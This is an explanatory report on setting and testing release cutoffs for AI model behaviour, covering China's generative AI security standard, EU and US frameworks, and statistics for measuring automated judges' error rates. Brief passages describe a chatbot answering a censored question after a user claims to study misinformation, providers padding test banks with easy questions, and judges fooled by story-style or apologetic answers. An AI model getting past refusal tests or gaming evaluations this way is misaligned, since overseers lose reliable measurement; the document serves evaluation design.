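The risks fall into five groups. The first is violations of "core socialist values," which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. The second is discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation. The third is commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and the fourth is harm to individuals, including defamation, invasion of privacy and damage to physical or mental health. The fifth applies to services with higher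 safety requirements, such as medical information, and covers answers that are unhelpful or grossly inaccurate.

This is broader than what most English-speaking readers would call safety, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* in the title can mean either safety or security. The standard's own English title uses "security". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because they read the text as mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

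*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the word "security" and describes political censorship as the standard's bottom line. The standard's text supports that reading. Political and discrimination risks get more test questions than the others, and they are the only risks that the keyword list and the must-refuse questions have to cover. "Harming the national image" is also vague enough to include ordinary criticism of the government. A model could therefore fail for accurately describing something the government wants to suppress, even though a foreign buyer might consider the answer good.

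### What a pooled rate can hide

The 10% cutoff applies to all 31 risks together. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum question counts show how much each group can affect the result.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total | Share of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5% |
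| Individual rights and interests | 7 | 20 | 140 | 7% |
| Services with higher safety requirements | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2% |
| Any of the risks, as the provider chooses | – | – | 870 | 43.5% |

Suppose a provider's 2,000 test questions include only the minimum 140 on individual rights. A model that gives harmful answers to all 140 but to no other questions has a failure rate of 7% and passes comfortably. The risk of endangering the user's health needs only 20 questions, so failing all of them adds just one percentage point to the failure rate. Political content has more protection as a group, since a model that failed all 400 of those questions would have a failure rate of 20%. But a model could fail every question on three of the eight political risks and still pass with a failure rate of 7.5%.

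The refusal tests have the same problem. At least 20 of the 500 must-refuse questions, or 4%, have to cover each risk, so a model could answer every question on one forbidden subject and stay within the 5% limit. It could also refuse every question about ethnicity and still pass the opposite test, which checks whether it refuses questions it should answer.

The camera company's gate has the same weakness. If 10 of its 500 questions are about the warranty, the assistant can get all ten wrong and still pass at exactly 2%, as long as it makes no other mistakes. A separate cutoff for each category would prevent this, but it would take many more questions, because with only 20 in a category, a single bad answer makes the failure rate 5%.

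Although the government sets the cutoff, the provider has a good deal of control over how hard the test is, because it can allocate 870 of the questions freely. If a model fails on 16% of the 1,130 required questions, that is about 181 failures. If the provider fills the rest of the bank with easy questions and the model fails on 1% of those, or about 9, the total is 190 failures, a rate of 9.5%. If the extra questions are as hard as the required ones, the rate is 16%. Bit Wise reports that providers must submit their question banks when they apply for approval, so regulators can at least look for this kind of padding.

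### Enforcement in China

The standard is formally a recommendation. Bit Wise, writing about a May 2024 draft, expected it to become binding in practice because providers use it to prepare their applications to the CAC. According to the China Media Project, an AI model must go through this filing process to be legal for use in China, and the process mainly tests whether the model is likely to violate core socialist values.

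Developers can run the tests in the standard themselves or hire an outside agency, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost nobody had hired one. Under the 2024 document, three responsible people had to sign an in-house assessment. A provider that missed a requirement could explain why and describe its plan for meeting it, and the report would conclude that the requirements were "partially met." A failure rate of 12% therefore didn't automatically stop a release, and the regulator had to decide what to do about it.

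The authorities also test models before release, and may reject one that passed its provider's own test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the CAC was making companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit models for testing, and that many of the questions were about politically sensitive issues and President Xi Jinping. Provincial offices of the CAC often want better results than the standard requires. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to have their models refuse at least 97% of the must-refuse questions, which in effect lowers the cutoff on forbidden answers from 5% to 3%.

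TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a cottage industry of agencies that help companies prepare their chatbots for the required tests. The standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model before retesting it. The tests are fairly simple. Bit Wise points out that they consist of questions and answers, with no deliberate attempts to trick the model, so a chatbot might pass by declining a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests, then answer when a user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. Bit Wise adds that such a basic trick doesn't work on commercial Chinese chatbots, partly because providers also monitor what users type and what the model writes.

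The rules on training data seem harder to enforce. CSET's introduction to its translation says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given cutthroat competition and how quickly Chinese companies update their models. This comes just after a description of new detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data, so the doubt probably has more to do with those rules than with the 10% cutoff. Chinese lawyers made a similar point to Bit Wise about tracing data and protecting copyright. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it. This is plausible because a regulator can question a finished chatbot in an afternoon but would need the company's cooperation to inspect billions of documents.

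### Criteria that the developer sets

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It requires developers to set their own criteria for deciding whether a severe risk is acceptable and to include a safety margin.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for the document a developer might write under the Code. It divides each severe risk into tiers and lists the safeguards required at each. A model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that these tiers are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice" and that developers can adopt others.

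The tiers are mostly capability thresholds, so they don't replace a cutoff for toxicity or faithfulness. METR's template mentions hallucination and bias as tendencies to consider when a developer decides which risks to analyze, but it gives no failure rate for either.

The safety margin would be useful for behavior gates too. It makes the test stricter to allow for what the developer doesn't know, whereas the margin in the earlier comparison with a previous version allowed the new model to be slightly worse. If the camera company can tolerate a true failure rate of 2% but thinks its measurement could be too low by half a percentage point, it should release the assistant only when the measured rate is 1.5% or less. The Chinese standard has no safety margin, so a model passes with exactly 100 bad answers in 1,000.

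A single government cutoff cannot suit every service. For example, a 10% limit that is reasonable for provocative political questions would be far too high for dosage advice from a medical chatbot. Developers can set criteria that fit the product, but they lose money when they delay a release, which gives them a reason to choose lenient ones. The Chinese standard doesn't fully remove that conflict of interest, because the developer still writes the questions and usually grades the answers.

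The United States leaves more of the details to companies than the EU does. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on in December. The companies will hire outside auditors and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and they must have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027.

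The published terms give no maximum rate for toxicity, unfaithful answers or any other behavior. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as calling for "minimum internal standards for internal controls." The story describes the controls as a way to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The controls are a response to AI agents that break into systems, and have little to do with what a chatbot tells customers. Since the standards are internal, each company can decide whether to include a number, and it could meet the January deadline without setting a release cutoff.

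## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

The Chinese standard sets no minimum accuracy for the automated tools that count bad answers, and the camera company's gate sets none for its judge. To measure the judge's TPR and FPR, the company needs a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have labelled and the judge then scores without access to the labels.

### Building the calibration set

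The company first turns its definition into a yes-or-no question, "Does any factual claim in this answer lack support in the fetched passages?" Labellers can argue at length over whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7, but the gate doesn't depend on that difference. The written criteria should also specify how to label known borderline cases, such as the assistant's correct but unsupported statement that the app runs on an iPhone 15.

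Next the company collects answers. If 2% of answers are failures, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten. If the judge caught eight of those ten, its true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. So the company deliberately adds failures. It can take answers from older, worse versions of the assistant, ask harder questions, or delete the passage that contains the answer and see what the assistant invents. Failures produced by deleting passages may be easier to spot than natural ones, so they shouldn't make up most of the set.

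Several people then label every answer independently. They shouldn't know the judge's verdict or which version wrote the answer, because a labeller who has seen a score of 2 will look for an error.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) followed most of these steps to build a judge of faithfulness. The researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview with a first draft of the judge's prompt and used its scores to pick a balanced sample of 540 answers. They labelled these by hand without seeing the scores or the names of the models that wrote the answers. Then they repeatedly rewrote the prompt to bring DeepSeek's scores closer to their labels, and checked the final version on another 108 labelled answers.

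The separate 108 matter because a prompt revised ten times to fix ten particular mistakes will do better on those answers than on new ones. Using the final labels to pick the best of several judges brings back a little of the same problem. The camera company might label 800 answers, use 300 to revise the prompt, and keep 500 for one measurement at the end. All answers to the same question should go into the same part, so that the final measurement doesn't include questions used to revise the prompt.

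In the study, judges also scored the answers for fluency. On average, Kimi K3 scored them 0.50 points lower than the human labellers did, and DeepSeek 0.72 points lower, and the gap depended on the language. If the camera company adds a German help page, it can't assume the error rates it measured in English apply to it.

### Reading the error table

Suppose the 500 answers the company kept back contain 100 real failures and 400 good answers, and the judge's verdicts come out like this.

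| | People: failure | People: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Judge passes the answer | 20 | 388 | 408 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The judge agrees with the labellers on 468 of 500 answers, or 93.6%. Its TPR is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its FPR is 12 out of 400, or 3%. With this many answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87% for the TPR and 1.7% to 5.2% for the FPR.

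In this set 87% of the flags are correct, but only because the company included so many failures. Suppose that 2% of answers fail in normal use and the judge checks 10,000 answers. It flags 160 of the 200 failures and 294 of the 9,800 good answers, so only about 35% of its 454 flags are correct. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but good answers now outnumber failures by 49 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so a small error rate on good answers produces more false flags than correct ones.

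Engineers who read these flags will spend about two-thirds of their time on answers with nothing wrong. The flag rate is 4.5%, more than twice the true failure rate, so the company has to correct for that when deciding whether the assistant passes. Raising the TPR would help little, since only 40% of flags would be correct even if the judge caught all 200 failures. Cutting the FPR from 3% to 1% instead would raise that share to 62%.

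Looking among answers the judge has already flagged is the quickest way to find failures for labelling, but it can badly distort the measurement. Suppose the company labels 250 of the 454 flagged answers and 250 of the 9,546 that passed. It would find about 88 failures in the first group and one in the second. The judge would appear to have caught 88 of 89 failures, a TPR of 99%, when the real figure is 80%, because the rest of the failures it missed are among the thousands of passed answers that nobody read.

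Weighting each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents, about 1.8 for a flagged answer and 38 for a passed one, brings the estimate back to 81%. But the estimate now depends heavily on the one missed failure the labellers found. If they had found two, it would be 68%.

A company learns very little from the raw agreement rate between its judge and human reviewers. If 2% of answers are failures, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the source documents only partly cover, reports the opposite mistake. The author labelled 20 answers by hand and compared the labels with scores from RAGAS, a standard automated metric for faithfulness. They agreed on 15, but RAGAS had scored all 20 as less than fully faithful, including the five that the author considered clean. A judge that flagged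 every answer without reading it would have matched the same 15 labels. No cutoff on the RAGAS scores separated the good answers from the bad.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, people fail 20% of the answers and the judge flags 18.4%. If both did so at random, they would agree on 0.20 × 0.184 + 0.80 × 0.816, or about 69%, of answers. They actually agree on 93.6%, so kappa is (0.936 − 0.690) / (1 − 0.690), or 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the 20 answers, RAGAS has a kappa of 0, as does a judge that passes everything.

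However, kappa depends on how common failures are. With the same TPR and FPR but a failure rate of 2%, the judge's kappa drops from 0.79 to 0.47. Kappas from sets with different shares of failures therefore aren't comparable. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss failures or to flag failures that aren't there. It is useful as a check on a high agreement figure, which can be misleading, but the company should base its decisions on the TPR and FPR.

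### When people disagree about the fault itself

All of these figures treat the human labels as correct. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had three trained annotators decide which of two answers was safer, and took the majority choice. Eleven model judges matched the majority only 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% of the time on questions about self-harm. Some of the gap is probably due to instructions, because the annotators had studied a detailed rubric with examples and the judges had received much less guidance.

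People's criteria also change as they grade answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) presented a tool called EvalGen that drafts judge prompts, asks the user to grade some answers, and keeps the prompts that best match those grades. Users needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift." Some criteria depended on the answers a user had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

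A labeller's criteria can change partway through the work. At the camera company, a labeller might fail every unsupported claim until the fortieth answer, which calls a camera "one of our most popular." No passage supports this, but failing the answer seems petty, so the labeller passes it and any sales talk after it. The labels before and after that point then follow different rules. The company can reduce this inconsistency by grading a trial batch and settling the criteria before the real labelling starts. If the criteria change again, someone has to relabel the earlier answers.

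When labellers disagree, the company should find out why before it takes a vote. Some disagreements are mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence in the warranty, and a second look settles them. Others come from different readings of the definition. Adding labellers won't resolve those, because five people can split over the iPhone 15 answer just as three can. Either whoever is responsible for the release has to make a ruling and add it to the criteria, or the company has to record the answer as disputed.

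*FaithBench* (2024), a set of summaries written by ten models and labelled by humans, keeps disputed cases visible in this way. It has two gray-area labels, "questionable" and "benign," besides "consistent" and "hallucinated." The iPhone 15 answer would probably count as benign.

Records of disagreements between labellers also make the error table more informative. Suppose the labellers were unanimous on 80 of the 100 failures and split two to one on the other 20. If the judge flagged 72 of the unanimous failures and 8 of the disputed ones, its TPR is 90% on clear failures and 40% on disputed ones. Twelve of its 20 misses are then answers that one of the three labellers also passed, and rewriting the judge's prompt won't help much until the company decides whether such answers should count as failures. The company can also calculate the assistant's failure rate twice, counting disputed answers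 first as failures and then as passes. If both rates are under 2%, the dispute doesn't affect the release.

### Wording and definitions

Seemingly trivial changes to a judge's instructions can have large effects. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for a safety judge, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. It labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Some prompts differed in method, such as checking each claim separately, but most of the variation came from surface wording. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave higher rates for almost every model than prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator."

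GPT-4.1's results varied least, from 3.2% to 5.2%, but with a release cutoff of 5% it would still have passed under eight of the wordings and failed under four. Zhang had no human labels and so couldn't tell which wording gave the most accurate result. A company with a calibration set can find out by running each candidate prompt on the labelled answers.

The definition in the prompt may also matter less than its author expects. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with and without a written safety policy and found them about equally accurate either way. The policy may simply have matched what the models had learned in training, so the researchers changed it. One variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a question about where to find help.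 On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%.

The judges could follow strange rules that didn't conflict with their training. Under a policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe, most of them got every item right. When the researchers kept the altered safety policies but replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. This suggests that they could apply the new definitions but relied on a learned sense of "unsafe" when the policy used that word.

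Alloula and colleagues didn't test faithfulness, but the camera company can easily check for the same problem by running the judge on the iPhone 15 answer and similar cases, first under a strict definition and then under a lenient one. If the verdicts don't change, the company's definition isn't determining them, and neutral labels may be worth trying. Explaining unfamiliar terms can also help. On 194 English prompts that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1, a score that combines missed failures and false flags, by 0.06. A judge with no information about the company's newest camera probably needs a similar note.

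### Style, reruns and related models

A judge's error rates also depend on how the answers are written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers to harmful requests in other styles. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Four specialized safety judges were less consistent, particularly when the answers read like stories.

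| Judge | TPR, original | TPR, as a story | FPR, original | FPR, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |

With only 50 harmful answers, each one is worth two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise. The HarmBench judge's fall of 12 answers out of 50 is harder to dismiss. If 10% of a model's answers were harmful, that judge would flag 28.6% of all its answers in the original style and 19.0% as stories. A developer who compared a new version with an old one, assuming the judge's errors cancel out, could mistake this for a large safety improvement when only the style had changed.

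An apology can have a similar effect, since models often apologize when they refuse a harmful request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed judges two copies of the same harmful answer, one with an apology added at the start, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy as safer almost every time, while Cohere's Command R tended to choose the other copy. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points. These figures come from 2024 judges choosing between pairs, so they don't carry over to a current judge that grades single answers. But such a judge can be tested the same way in minutes, by adding an apology to the start of some labelled failures and checking whether it still flags them.

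The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices on a rerun, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Most of the changes cancelled out, and no judge's overall win rates moved by more than a point. On a test of 500 answers, one point is five answers, so a gate that allows 10 failures has little room for that much movement. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend repeating runs and averaging them. Teams that use Gemini as a judge can't rely on the temperature setting, since Google (2026) deprecated it in July, according to the release notes for its developer service.

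Companies often buy the assistant's model and the judge from the same supplier, and the judge may favor that supplier's model. The evidence for this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* is suggestive at best. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku's answers scored 0.10 higher than a Llama model's on a measure the study calls boundary accuracy. The difference disappeared when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. Sonnet found more unsupported additions than Haiku had in both models' answers, with a larger increase for Haiku's (from 0.25 to 0.56) than for Llama's (from 0.26 to 0.41). Haiku may favor its own answers, or it may be lenient in general and miss the kind of error it tends to make. The study had only 30 cases, and both judges were Claude models. The camera company can avoid the question by measuring TPR and FPR on answers from the model it means to release, or by using a judge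 from another supplier.

Finally, some failures are hard to see. *FaithBench* uses articles whose summaries had often divided automated detectors, and the detectors of 2024 were right only about half the time on them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested six language models as judges on the same material. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of good answers they passed, ranged from 60.8% to 84.0%. Random guessing would score 50%, and the judge in the worked table scores 88.5%. A majority vote of three judges reached 80.7%, less than the best single judge.

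*FaithBench* contains only difficult cases, so these figures understate how well judges do on ordinary answers. They may still be relevant to a company that has nearly finished its repairs. Once engineers have removed the obvious fabrications, a larger share of the remaining failures will be subtle, and the judge's TPR will probably be lower than it was at the start.

### A new judge makes an old cutoff mean something else

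Suppose the supplier replaces the judge after the company has finished its calibration, and the new model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If 2% of the assistant's answers are unfaithful, the old judge flagged 4.5% of all answers and the new one flags 6.7%. The failure rate on the team's dashboard rises by about half, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The judge can change without any action by the company using it. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released in August, and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gate whose settings file named the old model would have kept running with the new one as its judge.

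Updating a judge model can make it stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that grade essays. Severity shifted in all five, in no consistent direction, and agreement with human graders clearly changed in four. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by more with version 4.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a system used Mistral-Small to score proposals and select the top 30%. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, the system kept producing scores with the same prompt and cutoff. But the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected set changed.

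Perspective API is the best-documented case. Retraining it nearly halved the number of prompts it labeled toxic in a standard set. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured that drop in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They also rescored stored answers from HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models and had been running for about six months. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic answers to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. With a release cutoff of 10%, the same answers would have failed under the old scorer and passed under the new one.

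As of early December 2026, the Perspective API still works, but it will shut down after December 31. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and higher quotas in February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets, so researchers can still compare other scorers with it after the shutdown. But nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, so a team whose gate depends on a Perspective cutoff has a few weeks left to compare Perspective with the replacement on its own labelled answers.

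Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmarks to keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the scorer has changed, and all earlier results need rescoring. The same precaution works for a release gate. The company should store its labelled answers, rerun the judge on them before every release decision and after any edit to the judge's prompt, and redo the error table if the verdicts have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a changed judge from a changed system, simulated a change of judge model by swapping in a smaller one, and a change of prompt by telling the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt.

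### Judges that abstain

A judge doesn't have to rule on every answer. It can abstain when it is unsure and leave the answer to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed a way to decide when it should do so, for judges that check whether a model has answered a factual question correctly. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false":

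entropy = −Σ p log p

The entropy is 0.06 if the judge splits its probability 99 to 1, 0.67 if the split is 60 to 40, and at most 0.69. The judge's verdict stands only if the entropy is below a threshold, which the researchers set using labelled answers. For each possible threshold, they count the verdicts that would stand and the errors among them, then calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate. If 200 verdicts stand and 4 are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper limit is about 4.5%, so the threshold meets a 5% target. If a higher threshold let 300 verdicts stand and 10 were wrong, the upper limit would be 5.6%, which misses the target. The researchers choose the threshold that lets the most verdicts stand while meeting the target.

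Before it abstains, the judge gets a second attempt with three web search results and a second threshold. Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to four sets of 2,000 questions, and the average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, model and question set. Web search greatly increased the share of answers the judges could rule on, from 7% to 82% for one judge on one question set with a 20% error target. With a 5% target, no judge ruled on more than 21% of the answers in any combination, and several ruled on almost none. Current commercial judges could probably rule on more.

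The experiment did not include the human step. The researchers left out the answers on which the judge abstained, and in the main results another language model supplied the "true" labels by comparing answers with a reference. Strictly, the statistical guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs of thresholds weakens it, so the researchers also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

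The camera company would need separate error targets for flagged and passed answers in its release gate, because a judge can meet an overall target without catching any failures. When 2% of answers fail, a judge that confidently passes everything is wrong only 2% of the time and meets a 5% target without ever abstaining. If the company lacks access to the judge's probabilities, it can run the judge several times on each answer and treat a split verdict as a sign of uncertainty.

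Suppose that on the 500 labelled answers the judge abstains 50 times, and that these 50 include 14 of the 20 failures it had missed and 8 of the 12 good answers it had wrongly flagged. If people label all 50 correctly, the TPR of judge and people together rises from 80% to 94%, and the FPR falls from 3% to 1%. At a failure rate of 2%, about 66% of flags would then be correct instead of 35%. The judge confidently passed the six remaining failures, so a confidence threshold strict enough to catch them would also send people many more good answers. To learn how common such failures are in new answers, the company must also have people read some of the confident passes.

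## Deciding pass or fail from a limited sample

The company now knows roughly how often its judge is wrong, but it still has to decide from a limited number of answers whether the assistant fails less than 2% of the time. A different draw of test prompts would have given a different result. This section assumes for now that every label is correct, which makes the size of this problem easier to see.

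### What a clean test shows

Reviewers check the assistant's answers to 149 randomly chosen customer questions and find no failures. If the true failure rate were at the 2% cutoff, the chance of 149 good answers in a row would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. The result therefore supports a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure, which passes assistants at or above the cutoff at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular assistant is below the cutoff, which also depends on how good the company's assistants tend to be.

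If a model gives n answers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 500 answers without a failure, the bound is 0.6%. A team that wants to show a toxicity rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 answers with no toxic ones.

If the test finds failures, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a test of that size would find that few or fewer only 5% of the time. Four failures in 500 give an upper bound of 1.8%, and five give 2.1%. A company that wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% can therefore accept at most four failures in 500, even though 2% of 500 is ten.

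The next table shows an assistant's chance of passing the original gate of ten failures in 500 and each of three gates that require 95% confidence.

| True failure rate | At most 10 failures in 500 | None in 149 | At most 4 in 500 | At most 29 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Over 99% | 47% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 99% | 22% | 44% | 98% |
| 1.5% | 86% | 11% | 13% | 48% |
| 2% | 58% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
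| 3% | 11% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The original gate favors release and would pass an assistant with a 3% failure rate about one time in nine. The other three gates would rarely pass that assistant, but the smallest one blocks an assistant with a 1% failure rate, half the permitted rate, nearly four times in five. Changing the number of allowed failures reduces either false passes or false blocks but increases the other. The company needs more prompts to reduce both.

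The Chinese standard also favors the model when the evidence is uncertain. A model that truly fails on 10% of the questions has a slightly better than even chance of producing 100 or fewer bad answers in 1,000. The limit would have to be 84 for a pass to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 10%.

### Converting flags into failures

A judge's flags come from two groups of answers. It flags the share TPR of the failing answers and the share FPR of the good ones, so:

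flag rate = TPR × failure rate + FPR × (1 − failure rate)

Collecting the terms gives:

flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate

The judge in the error table has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 3%. If 2% of the assistant's answers are unfaithful, the judge flags 3% + 77% × 2%, or 4.54%, of all answers. It would flag about 3% of answers even from a flawless assistant, which would therefore fail a 2% cutoff on the raw flag rate. A judge that misses many unfaithful answers can instead let a failing assistant through. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.5%, an assistant that fails on 2.5% of answers has an expected flag rate of 1.99%, just below the cutoff.

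Turning the equation around gives an estimate of the failure rate:

failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the test answers and the labelled ones.

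That interval can be very wide. The company's labelled set of 100 failing and 400 good answers put the FPR between 1.7% and 5.2%. With 227 flags in 5,000 answers, a flag rate of 4.54%, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.6% if the FPR is really 1.7%. If the FPR is 5.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which means false flags alone could account for every flag. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 4.1%, so the result is of little use for a 2% gate.

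Errors in the false positive rate affect the estimate far more than errors in the true positive rate. Near a failure rate of 2%, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, while an error of ten points in the true positive rate moves it by about 0.3.

### A cutoff that allows for the judge's uncertain error rates

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same equation into a pass/fail test. It starts from the assumption that the model is at or above the release cutoff, and passes the model only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. For the camera company, with false passes limited to 5%, the steps are:

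1. Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from the labelled answers (80% and 3%).
2. Convert the release cutoff into a flag rate. A failure rate of 2% corresponds to 4.54%.
3. Work out the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the comparison.
4. Lower the flag-rate cutoff by 1.645 standard errors. A normal distribution falls that far below its average only 5% of the time.
5. Run the judge on a large set of unlabelled answers, and pass the assistant if its flag rate is below the lowered cutoff.

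The third step adds up three sources of uncertainty:

(standard error)² = c(1 − c)/N + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/F + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/G

Here r is the release cutoff, c is the corresponding flag rate, and N is the number of answers the judge scores. F and G are the numbers of failing and good answers in the labelled set. The table shows the results for 5,000 judged answers and 100 labelled failures, first with 400 good labelled answers and then with 4,000.

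| | 400 good labelled answers | 4,000 good labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the 5,000 judged answers (millionths) | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Uncertainty about the TPR (millionths) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty about the FPR (millionths) | 69.9 | 7.0 |
| Standard error | 0.89 points | 0.40 points |
| The flag rate must be below | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Corresponding true failure rate | 0.1% | 1.1% |

With 400 good labelled answers, the company's 2% gate is in effect a limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Even a flawless assistant would pass only about 53% of the time, because the judge's false flags alone produce a flag rate close to the maximum allowed. Having the judge score an unlimited number of answers would raise the effective limit only from about 0.1% to 0.2%. With 4,000 good labelled answers, a flawless assistant would pass about 99% of the time and one with a 1% failure rate about 61%.

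The company could also divide its 500 labels differently. Lee and colleagues give a rule for the split based on the flag rate and the judge's two error rates. Here, the rule gives about 55 failing and 445 good answers. That split also raises the corresponding failure rate only to about 0.2%, so the company mainly needs more labels.

Feng and colleagues tried their test on simulated data and three public datasets, repeating each setting 1,000 times. Two of the datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain online comments. For these, the model under test was a small toxicity classifier, and a failure was a misclassified comment. For the third, SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from the language model Alpaca-7B. The test kept false passes to about the intended 5%. It also passed good models more often than a test based on the human labels alone, provided the judge was accurate enough.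 In simulations with a TPR of 95%, this advantage was large when the FPR was 5% and gone when it was 50%. Those simulations used a release cutoff of 25%, where failures are much more common than in the camera company's case.

A version of the test that was given the judge's true TPR and FPR did better than every practical method. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap." For the camera company, the gap is between 0.1% and about 1.4%, the failure rate the gate would correspond to if the company knew both error rates exactly. The researchers narrowed the gap by ruling out implausible values, such as by assuming that the judge's FPR is below some limit. But if the assumption is wrong, the test can pass bad models more often than intended.

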